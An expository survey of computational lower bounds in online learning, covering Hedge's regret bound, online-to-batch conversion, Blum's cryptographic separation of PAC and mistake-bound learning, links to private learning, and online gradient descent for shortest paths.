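# Computational Hardness of Online Learning: When Low Regret May Be Out of Reach in Polynomial Time

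## Regret, expert advice and the cost of computing a prediction

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that treats prediction as a repeated game. In each round, a learner makes a prediction and then sees how well it did. The data need not come from a fixed probability distribution, and an adversary may even choose them to maximize the learner's loss. Examples include routing traffic through a network and filtering spam, where senders keep rewriting their messages to get past the filter. Because an adversary can make any learner's total loss large, theorists measure the learner against a benchmark, usually the best fixed rule in hindsight. The learner's total loss minus the benchmark's is the regret.

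A learner can have high regret because it must predict before it sees the answer, or because it lacks the time to compute a better prediction. For many problems, theorists know a strategy with close to the lowest possible regret, but it would take thousands of years to run, and every fast strategy they know has higher regret. Researchers study the computational hardness of online learning to find out whether these gaps are unavoidable or whether better fast algorithms remain to be found.

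### The game

The basic setting is prediction with expert advice. An expert is one member of a fixed set of N rules that the learner competes with. It could be a human forecaster, but more often it is a classifier, a route through a graph or a setting of some parameters. The game lasts T rounds, and round t goes like this:

1. The learner picks an expert, possibly at random.
2. The adversary reveals a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1 for every expert i.
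3. The learner suffers the loss of the expert it picked.

After T rounds, the regret is the learner's total loss minus the smallest total loss of any single expert. The best expert here is the comparator, the rule the learner is measured against. In some problems the comparator may change its decision from time to time. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per round then approaches the comparator's.

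Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, though Savage disliked the word because he found it "charged with emotion". It also credits James Hannan, who in 1957 designed a randomized strategy for repeated games whose average regret approaches zero.

A learner that picks one expert each round must randomize to guarantee low regret. Suppose there are two experts and the learner picks between them deterministically. The adversary can work out each pick in advance, give that expert a loss of 1 and give the other a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The two experts' losses also sum to T, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2 for any deterministic method, however much computation it uses. Orabona explains that the learner can avoid this by flipping coins, provided the adversary must fix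 each round's losses without seeing that round's flips. Theorems then bound the expected regret, where the expectation is over the learner's own randomness.

Regret also depends on how much the learner sees after each round. With full-information feedback it sees the losses of all N experts, and with bandit feedback it sees only the loss of the expert it picked. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares an investor, who can look up the next day how every stock performed, with a doctor, who learns how a patient responded to one treatment but not how they would have responded to the others. The standard algorithm for bandit feedback, EXP3, divides the loss it observed by the probability of having picked that expert and sets its estimates for the other experts to zero. These estimates are right on average but very noisy, and the regret bound becomes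 √(2TN ln N), which is large when there are many experts because N itself is under the root. Lower bounds for full information also apply to bandit feedback, because a learner that sees every loss can ignore all but one. So if no efficient learner succeeds with full information, none succeeds with bandit feedback.

### Exponential weights

With full information one algorithm is nearly unbeatable. It goes by several names (exponential weights, multiplicative weights, weighted majority), and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire called their version Hedge. It keeps a weight for every expert and shrinks the weight exponentially as the expert's losses mount up. Write L_t(i) for the total loss of expert i after t rounds, and let η > 0 be a number called the learning rate. In round t, Hedge picks expert i with probability

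p_t(i) = exp(−η L_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L_{t−1}(j)).

In other words, after each round the algorithm multiplies the probability of expert i by exp(−η ℓ_t(i)) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret on every sequence of losses in [0,1] is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, W_t = Σ_i exp(−η L_t(i)), which starts at W_0 = N. From one round to the next this sum changes by the factor Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)), an average of exponentials under Hedge's own distribution. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, puts that average at no more than exp(−η m_t + η²/8), where m_t is Hedge's expected loss in round t. Multiply over all T rounds, and write M for Hedge's total expected loss:

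W_T ≤ N · exp(−ηM + η²T/8).

But W_T is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including the best expert's, exp(−η L_best). Combine the two inequalities, take logarithms and divide by η, and the result is

M − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the algorithm takes too long to settle on good experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the algorithm reacts too strongly to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes each term equal to √(T ln N / 8), which gives the bound. This choice requires knowing T in advance. A learner that does not know T can restart Hedge in blocks of doubling length, which by Seldin's calculation multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

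No learner can improve on this bound in general, however long it computes. Suppose each expert's loss in each round is a separate fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Any learner's expected loss over T rounds is then T/2, but the best of the N experts is expected to lose less. Seldin gives a theorem showing that for large N and T the difference approaches √(T ln N / 2), which matches the bound, including its constant. So for unstructured experts the bound is also the information-theoretic regret, the lowest regret possible with unlimited running time. In a structured class, where the experts' losses depend on one another, the information-theoretic regret may be lower.

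### A hundred items and two labels

The bound depends on the number of experts, N, only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly even when the class of experts is enormous. For example, if there are 100 items with two possible labels each, and every complete labeling is an expert, then N = 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. In each round the adversary names an item, the learner guesses its label, and the adversary reveals an answer, which may contradict its earlier answer for the same item. Each wrong guess adds 1 to the learner's loss.

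Here ln N is about 69.3, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most √(10,000 × 69.3 / 2), or about 589. If the best of the roughly 10^30 labelings makes 1,000 mistakes, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most 1,589. Guessing by coin flip would give 5,000 on average.

A direct implementation of Hedge stores a weight for each expert and updates all the weights every round, so each round takes time proportional to N. A machine that made 10^18 updates a second would need about 40,000 years for a single round.

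Hedge can be run efficiently in this game because each round concerns only one item. The weight of a labeling is therefore a product of 100 factors, one for each item, and drawing a labeling from Hedge's distribution is the same as flipping 100 independent biased coins. So 100 small copies of Hedge, with two weights each, behave exactly like the big one. They need 200 numbers instead of 10^30, and the regret bound is still 589. *Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time* (2018) treats the general case, in which an expert is a string of n bits and its loss is linear in those bits. If the loss in a single round can be as large as n, exponential weights over all 2^n strings has regret at most 2n^(3/2) √(T ln 2).

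The shortcut no longer works if the adversary names two items in each round and the loss depends on both labels together. The factors then tie pairs of items to each other, so the distribution doesn't split into independent coins. Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues (2018) study this game with n items and L possible labels in *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning*. They note that weighted majority over all L^n labelings has the optimal regret, of order √(nT ln L), but is inefficient. For two labels, a different algorithm, which Paul Christiano published in 2014, is efficient and comes within a constant factor of that optimum. For many labels, the best efficient regret they obtain is of order √(nLT), which grows with √L rather than √(ln L).

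Exponentially large classes are common in practice. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) mentions the set of all paths in a graph and the set of all subsets of a ground set. Many such classes have enough structure for a fast algorithm, but for many others no one has found one.

### What counts as efficient

An efficient learner is an algorithm, possibly randomized, whose total running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and the size of the problem's description. In the labeling game the description has size n = 100, not N = 2^n, so a running time of n³T is efficient and 2^n · T is not. The computational gap is the difference between the lowest regret that an efficient learner can reach and the information-theoretic regret.

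An efficient learner may take time polynomial in the number of rounds, T. Once T is as large as N, plain Hedge counts as efficient, because it takes time of order NT, which is at most T². Computational gaps for expert problems can therefore exist only while T is much smaller than N.

A proper learner commits to one of the experts in every round, perhaps drawn at random. An improper learner can make predictions that match no single expert in the class. In the game with pairs of items, a proper learner fixes a full labeling before it learns which pair is coming, while an improper learner sees the pair first and answers for that pair alone, so its answers across rounds may fit no common labeling. This freedom can make the computation much easier, so a lower bound that covers improper learners is stronger than one that covers only proper ones.

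Statements about what efficient algorithms can and cannot do lean on four classes of yes/no problems:

- P contains the problems that a deterministic algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.
- RP contains the problems with a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that never answers "yes" wrongly and recognizes a true "yes" at least half the time.
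- BPP contains the problems with a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input.

P lies inside RP, and RP lies inside both NP and BPP. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but nearly all complexity theorists expect that it does not.

### From online learning to random examples

Much of what theorists know about hard learning problems concerns batch, or statistical, learning. In this setting, examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and the learner aims to output a single rule with low risk, meaning low expected loss on a fresh example. Online-to-batch conversion connects this setting with the online game.

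When an online learner receives T independent random examples one at a time, the rule x_t that it uses in round t depends only on the first t − 1 examples. Example t is therefore independent of x_t, so the expected loss in round t equals the risk of x_t. The total expected loss is the sum of the risks of x_1, …, x_T, and it exceeds the total expected loss of any fixed comparator by at most the regret. A rule chosen uniformly at random from these T rules therefore has expected risk at most that of the best comparator plus Regret/T. In the labeling game, where the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 589, the extra risk is at most 0.059.

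Orabona also gives a version that holds with probability 1 − δ for losses in [0,1] and a deterministic learner, with an additional term 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T) in the bound. If the risk is convex, the average of the T rules does as well as the random pick. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) credits the early form of the conversion to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, who turned algorithms with a bounded number of mistakes into batch learners, and the general framework to Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

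The conversion adds almost nothing to the running time, so an efficient online learner with low regret yields an efficient batch learner. Therefore, if a class is hard to learn from random examples, and the hardness result covers the kind of rule the online learner uses, no efficient online learner can have low regret on it.

### How to read a computational lower bound

A computational lower bound on regret is a theorem that no efficient learner has regret below a stated rate if some other problem is hard. The usual proof is a reduction, a fast procedure that turns instances of the hard problem into online learning instances, so that an efficient learner with regret below the stated rate would solve the hard problem efficiently. Such theorems tend to have many qualifications, which contain most of their content.

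*Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) gives an example of a computational lower bound on regret. The learner plays points in a d-dimensional ball, and the losses are convex functions with a certain amount of curvature. The comparator may switch its decision k times but uses only two different points. When k grows like d^θ for a positive rational θ, the main theorem shows that no randomized polynomial-time learner can guarantee expected regret of order k^a d^b, up to logarithmic factors, for any a, b ≥ 0 with θa + b < θ + 1/2. The theorem assumes the hardness of a hypergraph version of the planted clique problem, the task of detecting a group of fully connected vertices hidden in a random network.

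The rate is easiest to see with θ = 1, so that k and d grow together. A slow algorithm has regret of order d, while Assos and colleagues' best efficient algorithm has regret of order d². Given the assumption, their theorem rules out efficient algorithms with regret d^c for any c below 3/2. Efficient learners must therefore have higher regret than slow ones, but their best possible rate is unknown and could lie anywhere between d^1.5 and d².

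When θ is at most 1/2, so that the comparator switches no more than about √d times, the theorem still holds but is not evidence of a computational gap, because the excluded rates all lie below d and even the slow algorithm has regret of order d. In the hard instances, the number of rounds T is polynomial in d. This is necessary because a learner with exponentially many rounds would also have exponential time. For the game of Awasthi and colleagues, the lower bound excludes regret of order √(nL^c T) for every c below 1, where L is the number of labels, again under a planted clique assumption. This bound concerns large L, so it does not rule out Christiano's algorithm for two labels.

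All of these statements are also asymptotic, so they don't apply to a particular game with 100 items and 10,000 rounds, where an exponential-time algorithm with a small enough exponent might be usable.

Both theorems cover randomized and improper learners. In the theorem of Assos and colleagues, for instance, the learner may play any point of the ball, although the comparator is limited to two points. If the theorem covered only learners that switch between two points, a less restricted algorithm might still do better.

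The assumption needed for a lower bound also depends on whether the learner is deterministic or randomized. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) gives an example based on CLIQUE, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. The learner earns the full reward of 1 only when its action picks out such a set of vertices, and otherwise falls short by at least a fixed margin. The adversary can keep every observation consistent with all the cliques of size k, so the feedback does not help the learner find one. A deterministic learner with low enough regret would have to find a clique, which would give P = NP. A randomized learner would find one only with a certain probability, but because a clique is easy to check, this would give NP = RP. A lower bound for randomized learners therefore needs the assumption that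 NP ≠ RP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Why there is always an assumption

An unconditional proof that a gap exists would be more satisfying. For the problems above, though, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP then an efficient learner can imitate Hedge.

Suppose a string of n bits describes each expert, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check that a string is a valid expert and compute that expert's loss in any given round. Labelings and paths in a graph are examples. At the start of round t, the learner can compute the weight exp(−ηL(x)) of any one expert x by adding up its past losses. It cannot list all the weights, but it only needs to draw one random expert with probability proportional to its weight.

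To sample an expert in proportion to its weight, we can turn weights into counts. We choose a large whole number M and consider all pairs (x, j) in which x is an expert and j is a whole number between 1 and M · exp(−ηL(x)). Apart from rounding, the number of pairs containing an expert is proportional to its weight, so choosing a pair uniformly at random and discarding j gives each expert with the right probability. M has to be big enough that even the worst expert belongs to many pairs. The smallest possible weight is exp(−ηT). In the labeling game, with η about 0.235 and T = 10,000, M therefore needs roughly 3,400 binary digits, plus a few dozen more for accuracy. The length of M is polynomial in n and T.

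Anyone can check in polynomial time whether a given pair belongs to the set, so the pairs are certificates in the sense of NP. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, showed how to draw such certificates uniformly in randomized polynomial time, given a subroutine for problems one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts from P and NP. Roughly, the algorithm builds a certificate one bit at a time. It estimates what share of the remaining certificates have a 0 in the next position, then sets that bit to 0 with that probability. The estimates are difficult, which is why the algorithm needs the subroutine. But if P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P, and the subroutine runs in polynomial time too.

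The errors add little to the regret. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so if the learner's distribution in each round is within 1/T of Hedge's in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), its expected loss rises by at most 1/T per round and at most 1 over the whole game. The learner in the labeling game would then run in polynomial time and have regret of at most 590.

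So P = NP would give an efficient learner with regret √(T ln N / 2) + 1 for every class of this kind. An unconditional proof that efficient learners must do noticeably worse than √(T ln N / 2) on such a class would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. The same reasoning extends to the problem of Assos and colleagues. The learner treats each possible path of the comparator, rounded to a fine grid, as an expert and plays the weighted average of the experts' points. Averaging polynomially many random draws approximates this point closely enough.

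The argument compares efficient learners with exponential weights, but on some structured classes the best achievable regret, ignoring computation, is lower than that of exponential weights. An optimal strategy may have to consider every possible continuation of the game, and P = NP is not known to make that easy. The argument also needs its condition on the losses. If the learner can access the losses only by querying a black box, a proof can count queries and needs no hardness assumption. Hazan and Koren prove an unconditional bound this way, even for learners with an optimization oracle, a subroutine that returns the best expert for any past data in one step.

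Where the argument does apply, proving a lower bound requires an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and many of the lower bounds rely on much stronger ones. The assumption that planted cliques are hard to detect implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the hidden clique. No one knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst instances of a problem and could hold even if random instances were all easy. Cryptographic assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP for the same reason, and Avrim Blum used one in 1990 to separate online learning from learning from random examples.

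## 1990: a class learnable from random examples but not online

Blum's result concerns a simpler version of the online game, in which one expert is always right. The experts are N functions that each label every n-bit string with 0 or 1, and the adversary must take all its labels from one of them. The rounds go as in the labeling game, with strings in place of items. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, judged a learner by the most mistakes any adversary could force it to make, which theorists call the mistake-bound model. The best expert makes no mistakes, so the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. An efficient learner in this model takes polynomial time per round and makes at most polynomially many mistakes in n, however long the game lasts.

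With unlimited computing time, a learner can use a simple strategy called the halving algorithm. It starts with a list of all N functions in the class, keeps those that agree with every label so far, and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the functions on the list were wrong too, and the algorithm deletes them. The true function always stays on the list, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

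In the labeling game with 100 items, an adversary that had to answer consistently could therefore force at most 100 mistakes, even over a million rounds. Halving sometimes does better. In an example from Littlestone, the class consists of the 2ⁿ functions that each label a single string 1 and all others 0, and halving makes at most one mistake. But a direct implementation of halving has to go through a list of N functions, just as Hedge has to update N weights.

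### One-way and pseudorandom functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x of length n, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input with the same output. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate for a one-way function.

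A pseudorandom function family contains a function F_s for each n-bit key s. Anyone who knows the key can evaluate F_s quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F_s, for a random s, from a truly random function with more than negligible advantage, even if it can query the function on inputs of its choice. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build such families in the 1980s, in *How to Construct Random Functions*. Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions* that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Neither can exist if P = NP, because an efficient algorithm could then find a key that fits the observed values.

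### The simplest hard class

Let the experts be the 2ⁿ functions F_s of a pseudorandom family, each with a one-bit output. Halving makes at most n mistakes on this class. Suppose the adversary draws a key s at random and presents an efficient learner with T different inputs, where T is polynomial in n.

If F_s were replaced by a truly random function, the label of each new input would be a fair coin flip, independent of everything the learner has seen. The learner would then err with probability exactly 1/2 in every round and make T/2 mistakes on average.

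If the learner averaged only (1/2 − γ)T mistakes against F_s, we could build a test that distinguishes pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. The test picks a round t at random, runs the learner through that round with labels from the unknown function, and outputs 1 if the learner errs in round t. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 if the function is truly random and 1/2 − γ if it is pseudorandom. By the definition of pseudorandomness, γ must be negligible.

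With 128-bit keys and 10,000 rounds, the halving algorithm makes at most 128 mistakes. If the family is secure at that key length, an efficient learner makes about 5,000, about as many as random guessing would.

This is already a very large computational gap, but it does not depend on the adversary's power to choose the order, because the argument works just as well for random inputs. Bogdanov and Rosen make the same argument for learning from random examples, where a number of examples proportional to n contains enough information to predict with 99% accuracy, but no efficient learner can use it.

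### The question Blum answered

The standard model of learning from random examples is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Blum calls the distribution-free model. It is batch learning in which some function in the class labels every example correctly. The learner must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of the distribution.

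Online-to-batch conversion turns an efficient learner in the mistake-bound model into an efficient PAC learner. For functions on n-bit strings, the converse is also true if running time doesn't matter, because the halving algorithm makes only polynomially many mistakes on any class that is learnable from polynomially many random examples. Blum's *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* proved that the converse fails for polynomial-time learners if one-way functions exist. He presented the result at a conference in 1990 and published the journal version in 1994.

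### Labels that are easy in one direction

Blum needed labels that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples but not from examples in the worst order. He started from the construction of Goldreich and colleagues, which uses a pseudorandom generator G. This is a fast function that turns k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. G₀(v) is the left half of G's output on v, and G₁(v) is the right half.

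A binary tree has a secret k-bit seed s at its root, and each node v has left child G₀(v) and right child G₁(v). After k levels there are 2^k leaves. The binary digits of a leaf's index i give the path to it from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The label b_i is the last bit of leaf i.

So far this is a pseudorandom function, and its labels are hard to predict in any order. Blum then attaches hints to each index. The string σ_i consists of i followed by the right child of every node at which the path to leaf i turns left, padded with zeros to length n = k(k + 1). The function c_s labels a string 1 if it equals σ_i for some i with b_i = 1, and 0 otherwise. There is one such function for each seed, so the class has 2^k members, where k is roughly √n.

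*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) gives a toy example with k = 2. Its generator maps 00 to 1000, 01 to 0110, 10 to 0111 and 11 to 1101. The seed is 10, which maps to 0111, so the root's children are 01 and 11.

| Index i | String σ_i | Leaf | Label b_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 11 10 | 01 | 1 |
| 01 | 01 11 00 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 01 00 | 11 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 00 00 | 01 | 1 |

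The path to leaf 01 turns left at the root, so σ₀₁ contains the value of the root's right child, 11. Anyone who has σ₀₁ can apply G to 11, get 1101, and read off the leaves with indices 10 and 11, both labeled 1.

The same trick works for any j > i. At the first digit where the two indices differ, i has a 0 and j has a 1, so σ_i contains the node at which the path to j branches off. Applying G repeatedly from that node produces leaf j and its hints. This gives the whole string σ_j and its label. It takes at most about k² applications of G, even if j is exponentially far from i. In earlier one-way sequences, the only known way to reach a later string without the seed was to compute all the strings in between.

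### Why random examples make the class easy

Blum's PAC learner collects examples and finds the smallest index, i, among those labeled 1. If every example is labeled 0, it always predicts 0. Otherwise it predicts 0 for any string whose index is below i. For a string with a larger index j, it computes σ_j and b_j from σ_i, then predicts b_j if the string is σ_j and 0 if not.

This rule errs only on strings with label 1 and an index below i. Let S be the shortest initial run of strings with label 1, in order of index, whose total probability is at least ε. If the sample contains any string in S, the rule's error is below ε. The probability that all m examples miss S is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than δ when m is at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For an error of 1% with 99% confidence, 461 examples are enough, whatever the size of the class.

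The learner must be able to jump forward because, under a uniform distribution, polynomially many random indices are typically exponentially far apart, so a learner that moved one step at a time could not get from one to the next in polynomial time. The learner is also improper, because its rule uses σ_i and it never finds the seed.

### Why the reverse order makes it hard

The adversary knows the seed and presents the strings from the highest index down, revealing each label after the learner's prediction. Each new string lets the learner compute only labels it has already seen. Since σ_i determines everything from the earlier rounds, it is enough to show that no efficient algorithm can predict b_i from σ_i.

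The proof replaces the tree with random strings, one level at a time:

1. The seed s does not appear in σ_i. If we replace the root's two children, G₀(s) and G₁(s), with independent random strings, an efficient algorithm's success rate changes only negligibly. Otherwise the algorithm would give us a way to tell G's output from random bits.
2. The node on the path to leaf i is now a fresh random string that does not appear in σ_i either, so we can do the same to its children, and so on down the tree.
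3. After k replacements, leaf i is a random string independent of σ_i. Its last bit is a fair coin flip, and every prediction is right exactly half the time.

The k negligible changes add up to a negligible change, so the original prediction also succeeds only about half the time. In Blum's version, an algorithm that distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones with advantage 1/Q would yield a test that breaks the generator with advantage at least 1/(2kQ).

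Now suppose an efficient learner guaranteed at most P(n) mistakes. It would err in at most a quarter of the first 4P(n) rounds, so for some index it would predict the label correctly with probability at least 3/4, which is impossible. An efficient learner errs in about half the rounds, while halving makes at most k mistakes. With k = 128, for example, each string has 16,512 bits, and in 10,000 rounds an efficient learner would make about 5,000 mistakes and halving at most 128.

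The class is hard for nearly every seed. Letting the learner ask for the labels of strings it chooses doesn't help, because to benefit, it would have to produce a valid σ_i it had not yet seen, which would also break the generator. Hazan and Koren restate the result for N experts. Online learning may need more than polynomial time in log N even when offline optimization takes only polynomial time in log N, as long as the optimizer may return a rule outside the class.

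### Regret and private learning

A mistake bound does not let the total number of mistakes grow with T, so a learner whose mistakes grew like √T would fail it and still have low regret. Bun (2020), in *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning*, showed that no efficient learner of this kind exists for Blum's class either. Suppose an efficient learner makes at most n^c · T^(1−η) mistakes on average, for some constants c and η > 0. Choose T = (4n^c)^(1/η), which is polynomial in n. The bound then equals T/4, and the reverse-order adversary gives the same contradiction as before. If the learner's regret were n√T, 16n² rounds would be enough. Some condition like η > 0 is necessary. For example, the bound nT/log₂ T grows more slowly than T but is at least T for every T from 2 up to 2ⁿ, so even random guessing meets it in that range.

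Bun's main subject was differential privacy, a guarantee that a learning algorithm's output reveals little about any single example. In its pure form, changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Approximate differential privacy also allows a small additive error. Earlier work had shown that a class is privately learnable from finitely many examples if and only if it has a finite mistake bound, but the proofs gave no fast way to turn a private learner into an online one.

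*Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (Gonen, Hazan and Moran, 2019) gives such a conversion for pure privacy. Suppose the private learner, given m₀ examples, finds a rule with error at most 1/4 at least half the time. The conversion runs this learner on m₀ copies of a dummy example. Real data would differ from the dummy data in at most m₀ places, so with privacy parameter ε = 0.1 the learner still outputs a good rule with probability at least e^(−0.1 m₀)/2. Among roughly e^(m₀) runs, at least one is very likely to produce a good rule.

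The online learner treats all the resulting rules as experts and runs multiplicative weights on them. This weak learner does somewhat better than guessing, and boosting, a method for combining many weak learners into a strong one, reduces the expected number of mistakes to order m₀ ln T. An adversary that adapts to the learner's predictions could learn which rules the learner drew, so the algorithm keeps T independent copies of the weak learner and uses each one's prediction only once.

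The conversion can be inefficient because it runs e^(m₀) experts, which is polynomial in n only if m₀ grows no faster than log n. Bun proved that Blum's class has an efficient pure-private learner that needs on the order of √n examples, so the conversion would have to run about e^(√n) experts. If one-way functions exist, the class is hard to learn online, so no other efficient conversion can work for all private learners either.

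Blum's PAC learner is not private, because its rule contains one of the examples, σ_i. Bun's learner first privately picks an index i* so that a small but not tiny share of the examples with label 1 lie below it. It then uses the forward method to compute σ_{i*} and its label separately from each of these examples. The results all agree, so the learner can publish them by a noisy vote without depending on any one example.

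Gonen and colleagues treated m₀ as a constant independent of n. Bun showed that for an infinite class, a pure-private learner with constant m₀ must output rules of infinite expected length, so it can't be efficient. The conversion by Gonen and colleagues still works when m₀ is small but may depend on n. The functions that label exactly one string 1 are an example, since a private learner for them needs only a constant number of examples at each n.

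### Later uses of the construction

The opposite conversion, from efficient online learners to efficient private ones, fails as well. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) starts from threshold functions, which label a number 1 if it is below some unknown cutoff. An online learner can find the cutoff by binary search, making at most d mistakes among 2^d numbers. If an encryption scheme reveals only the order of the numbers, binary search no longer works, because the learner cannot tell which guess would split the remaining range in half. The paper's scheme also reveals which of two distances is larger on a logarithmic scale, which is enough for an efficient online learner but not for an efficient private one. The result needs much stronger assumptions than one-way functions, roughly those that make indistinguishability obfuscation possible.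 This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same length and behavior a scrambled version came from.

Later work has also used Blum's class to separate online learning from other tasks. In the 2026 work on learning to sample, Kalavasis and colleagues study a learner that sees random examples of strings with label 1 and must generate new ones. They drop the seeds for which very few strings have label 1. On the remaining class, this task is easy but online learning is still hard. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient replicable learner for the original class. Replicable means that the learner usually outputs exactly the same rule on two independent samples if it uses the same random bits.

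In all of these results the adversary is efficient too, since anyone who knows the seed can list the strings backwards. The adversary's computing power may matter for other classes. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) separates online learning against efficient adversaries from online learning against inefficient ones, assuming that one-way functions exist and that a further conjecture holds.

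### What the separation leaves open

Blum called his class "very non-natural". As of 1994, every natural class with a known efficient PAC learner also had a known efficient learner in the mistake-bound model, although the online algorithm was sometimes harder to find. For decision lists (chains of if-then rules), for example, Ronald Rivest's PAC algorithm came before the online one. Blum left open whether any natural class separates the two models.

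More natural examples exist if "offline" means minimizing a single loss rather than learning from random examples. *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (Pedramfar, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that satisfy a weakened form of convexity with a parameter γ between 0 and 1, where γ = 1 is ordinary convexity. An efficient algorithm can minimize any single smooth loss of this kind. In the online setting, where the losses are at most zero, an efficient learner can achieve regret of order √T against γ times the best fixed point's total loss. For any fixed γ below 1, no efficient learner can get sublinear regret against a larger multiple unless NP = RP.

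This hardness has a different cause from Blum's. A loss such as −t² − t on the interval [0, 1] is easy to minimize, but such losses and a convex function can add up to a very complicated function, so even finding the best fixed point in hindsight is hard. In Blum's class, an efficient learner can fit all the past data but still cannot predict the next label.

Blum's separation is also all-or-nothing. Halving makes about √n mistakes in total, while an efficient learner errs in half of all rounds. In many practical problems, including the labeling game with pairs of items, efficient algorithms achieve sublinear regret, and the question is whether they can match the rate of a slow one. Blum's class doesn't help answer that question, because efficient learners do no better on it than coin flips. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gives a graded version in the mistake-bound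 model, where a learner can make fewer mistakes by running longer.

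## 2003 to 2012: fast algorithms for exponentially many experts

Many natural classes are easier to learn online than Blum's. Between 2003 and 2012, researchers found fast online algorithms for routing, ranking, planning and other problems with exponentially many experts, usually by converting an algorithm for the offline problem, in which all the losses are available in advance, into an online one. Hazan and Koren write that this work suggested that whatever can be done offline can also be done efficiently online. However, most of these conversions need linear or convex losses.

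Online shortest paths is the standard example. Every day a driver crosses a city, picking a route before seeing the traffic and afterwards learning how long every block took. Suppose the streets form a grid of 21 × 21 intersections, and the driver goes from the northwest corner to the southeast corner, always heading east or south. The grid has 840 blocks and about N = 1.4 × 10^11 routes, each 40 blocks long. If a block takes between 0 and 1 minute, a trip takes at most 40 minutes. For losses of this size, Hedge's regret bound after T days is 40√(T ln N / 2), or about 143√T minutes, but a direct implementation updates 1.4 × 10^11 weights after every trip.

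The offline problem is easy. To find the single best route over all past days, we add up the times for each block and run a shortest-path algorithm on the totals.

### Online gradient descent

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied games in which the learner plays a point in a convex set and the losses are convex functions. One of his examples was a factory that must decide what to produce before it learns what the products are worth. In his algorithm, online gradient descent, the learner takes a small step after each round in the direction that reduces that round's loss fastest. If the step leaves the set, the learner moves to the nearest point in it.

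Random routes form a convex set, although individual routes do not. In *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, Hazan (2019) describes a random route by the probability x_e that the driver uses each block e. These probabilities form a flow in which one unit leaves the start, one unit reaches the destination, and inflow equals outflow at every other intersection. A point in this set has 840 coordinates, one per block, instead of 1.4 × 10^11, one per route. To turn a flow back into a route, the driver chooses between the two streets at each intersection with probabilities proportional to their flows. The expected travel time is the sum over all blocks of x_e times the time on block e, which is linear in x.

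The regret bound follows from the distance between the learner's point x_t and the comparator u. Let f_t be the loss in round t and g_t its gradient at x_t. Because f_t is convex,

f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (x_t − u).

A step of size η, followed by the move back into the set, changes the squared distance to u as follows, where G is the greatest possible length of a gradient:

|x_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |x_t − u|² − 2η g_t · (x_t − u) + η²G².

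Whenever the learner loses much more than u does, it also moves closer to u. This cannot go on for long, because the distance starts at no more than the diameter D of the set. Summing over all T rounds gives regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, which equals DG√T for η = D/(G√T). Hazan gives a version with shrinking steps that does not require T in advance and has regret of at most 1.5 DG√T. He also shows that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than DG√T in general. On the street grid, D = √80 and G = √840, so the bound is about 259√T minutes.

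The first inequality requires convexity. Suppose the learner plays a number between −1 and 1 and the loss is always 1 − x², which is not convex. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so a learner that starts there never moves and loses 1 in every round, even though the loss is 0 at both endpoints.

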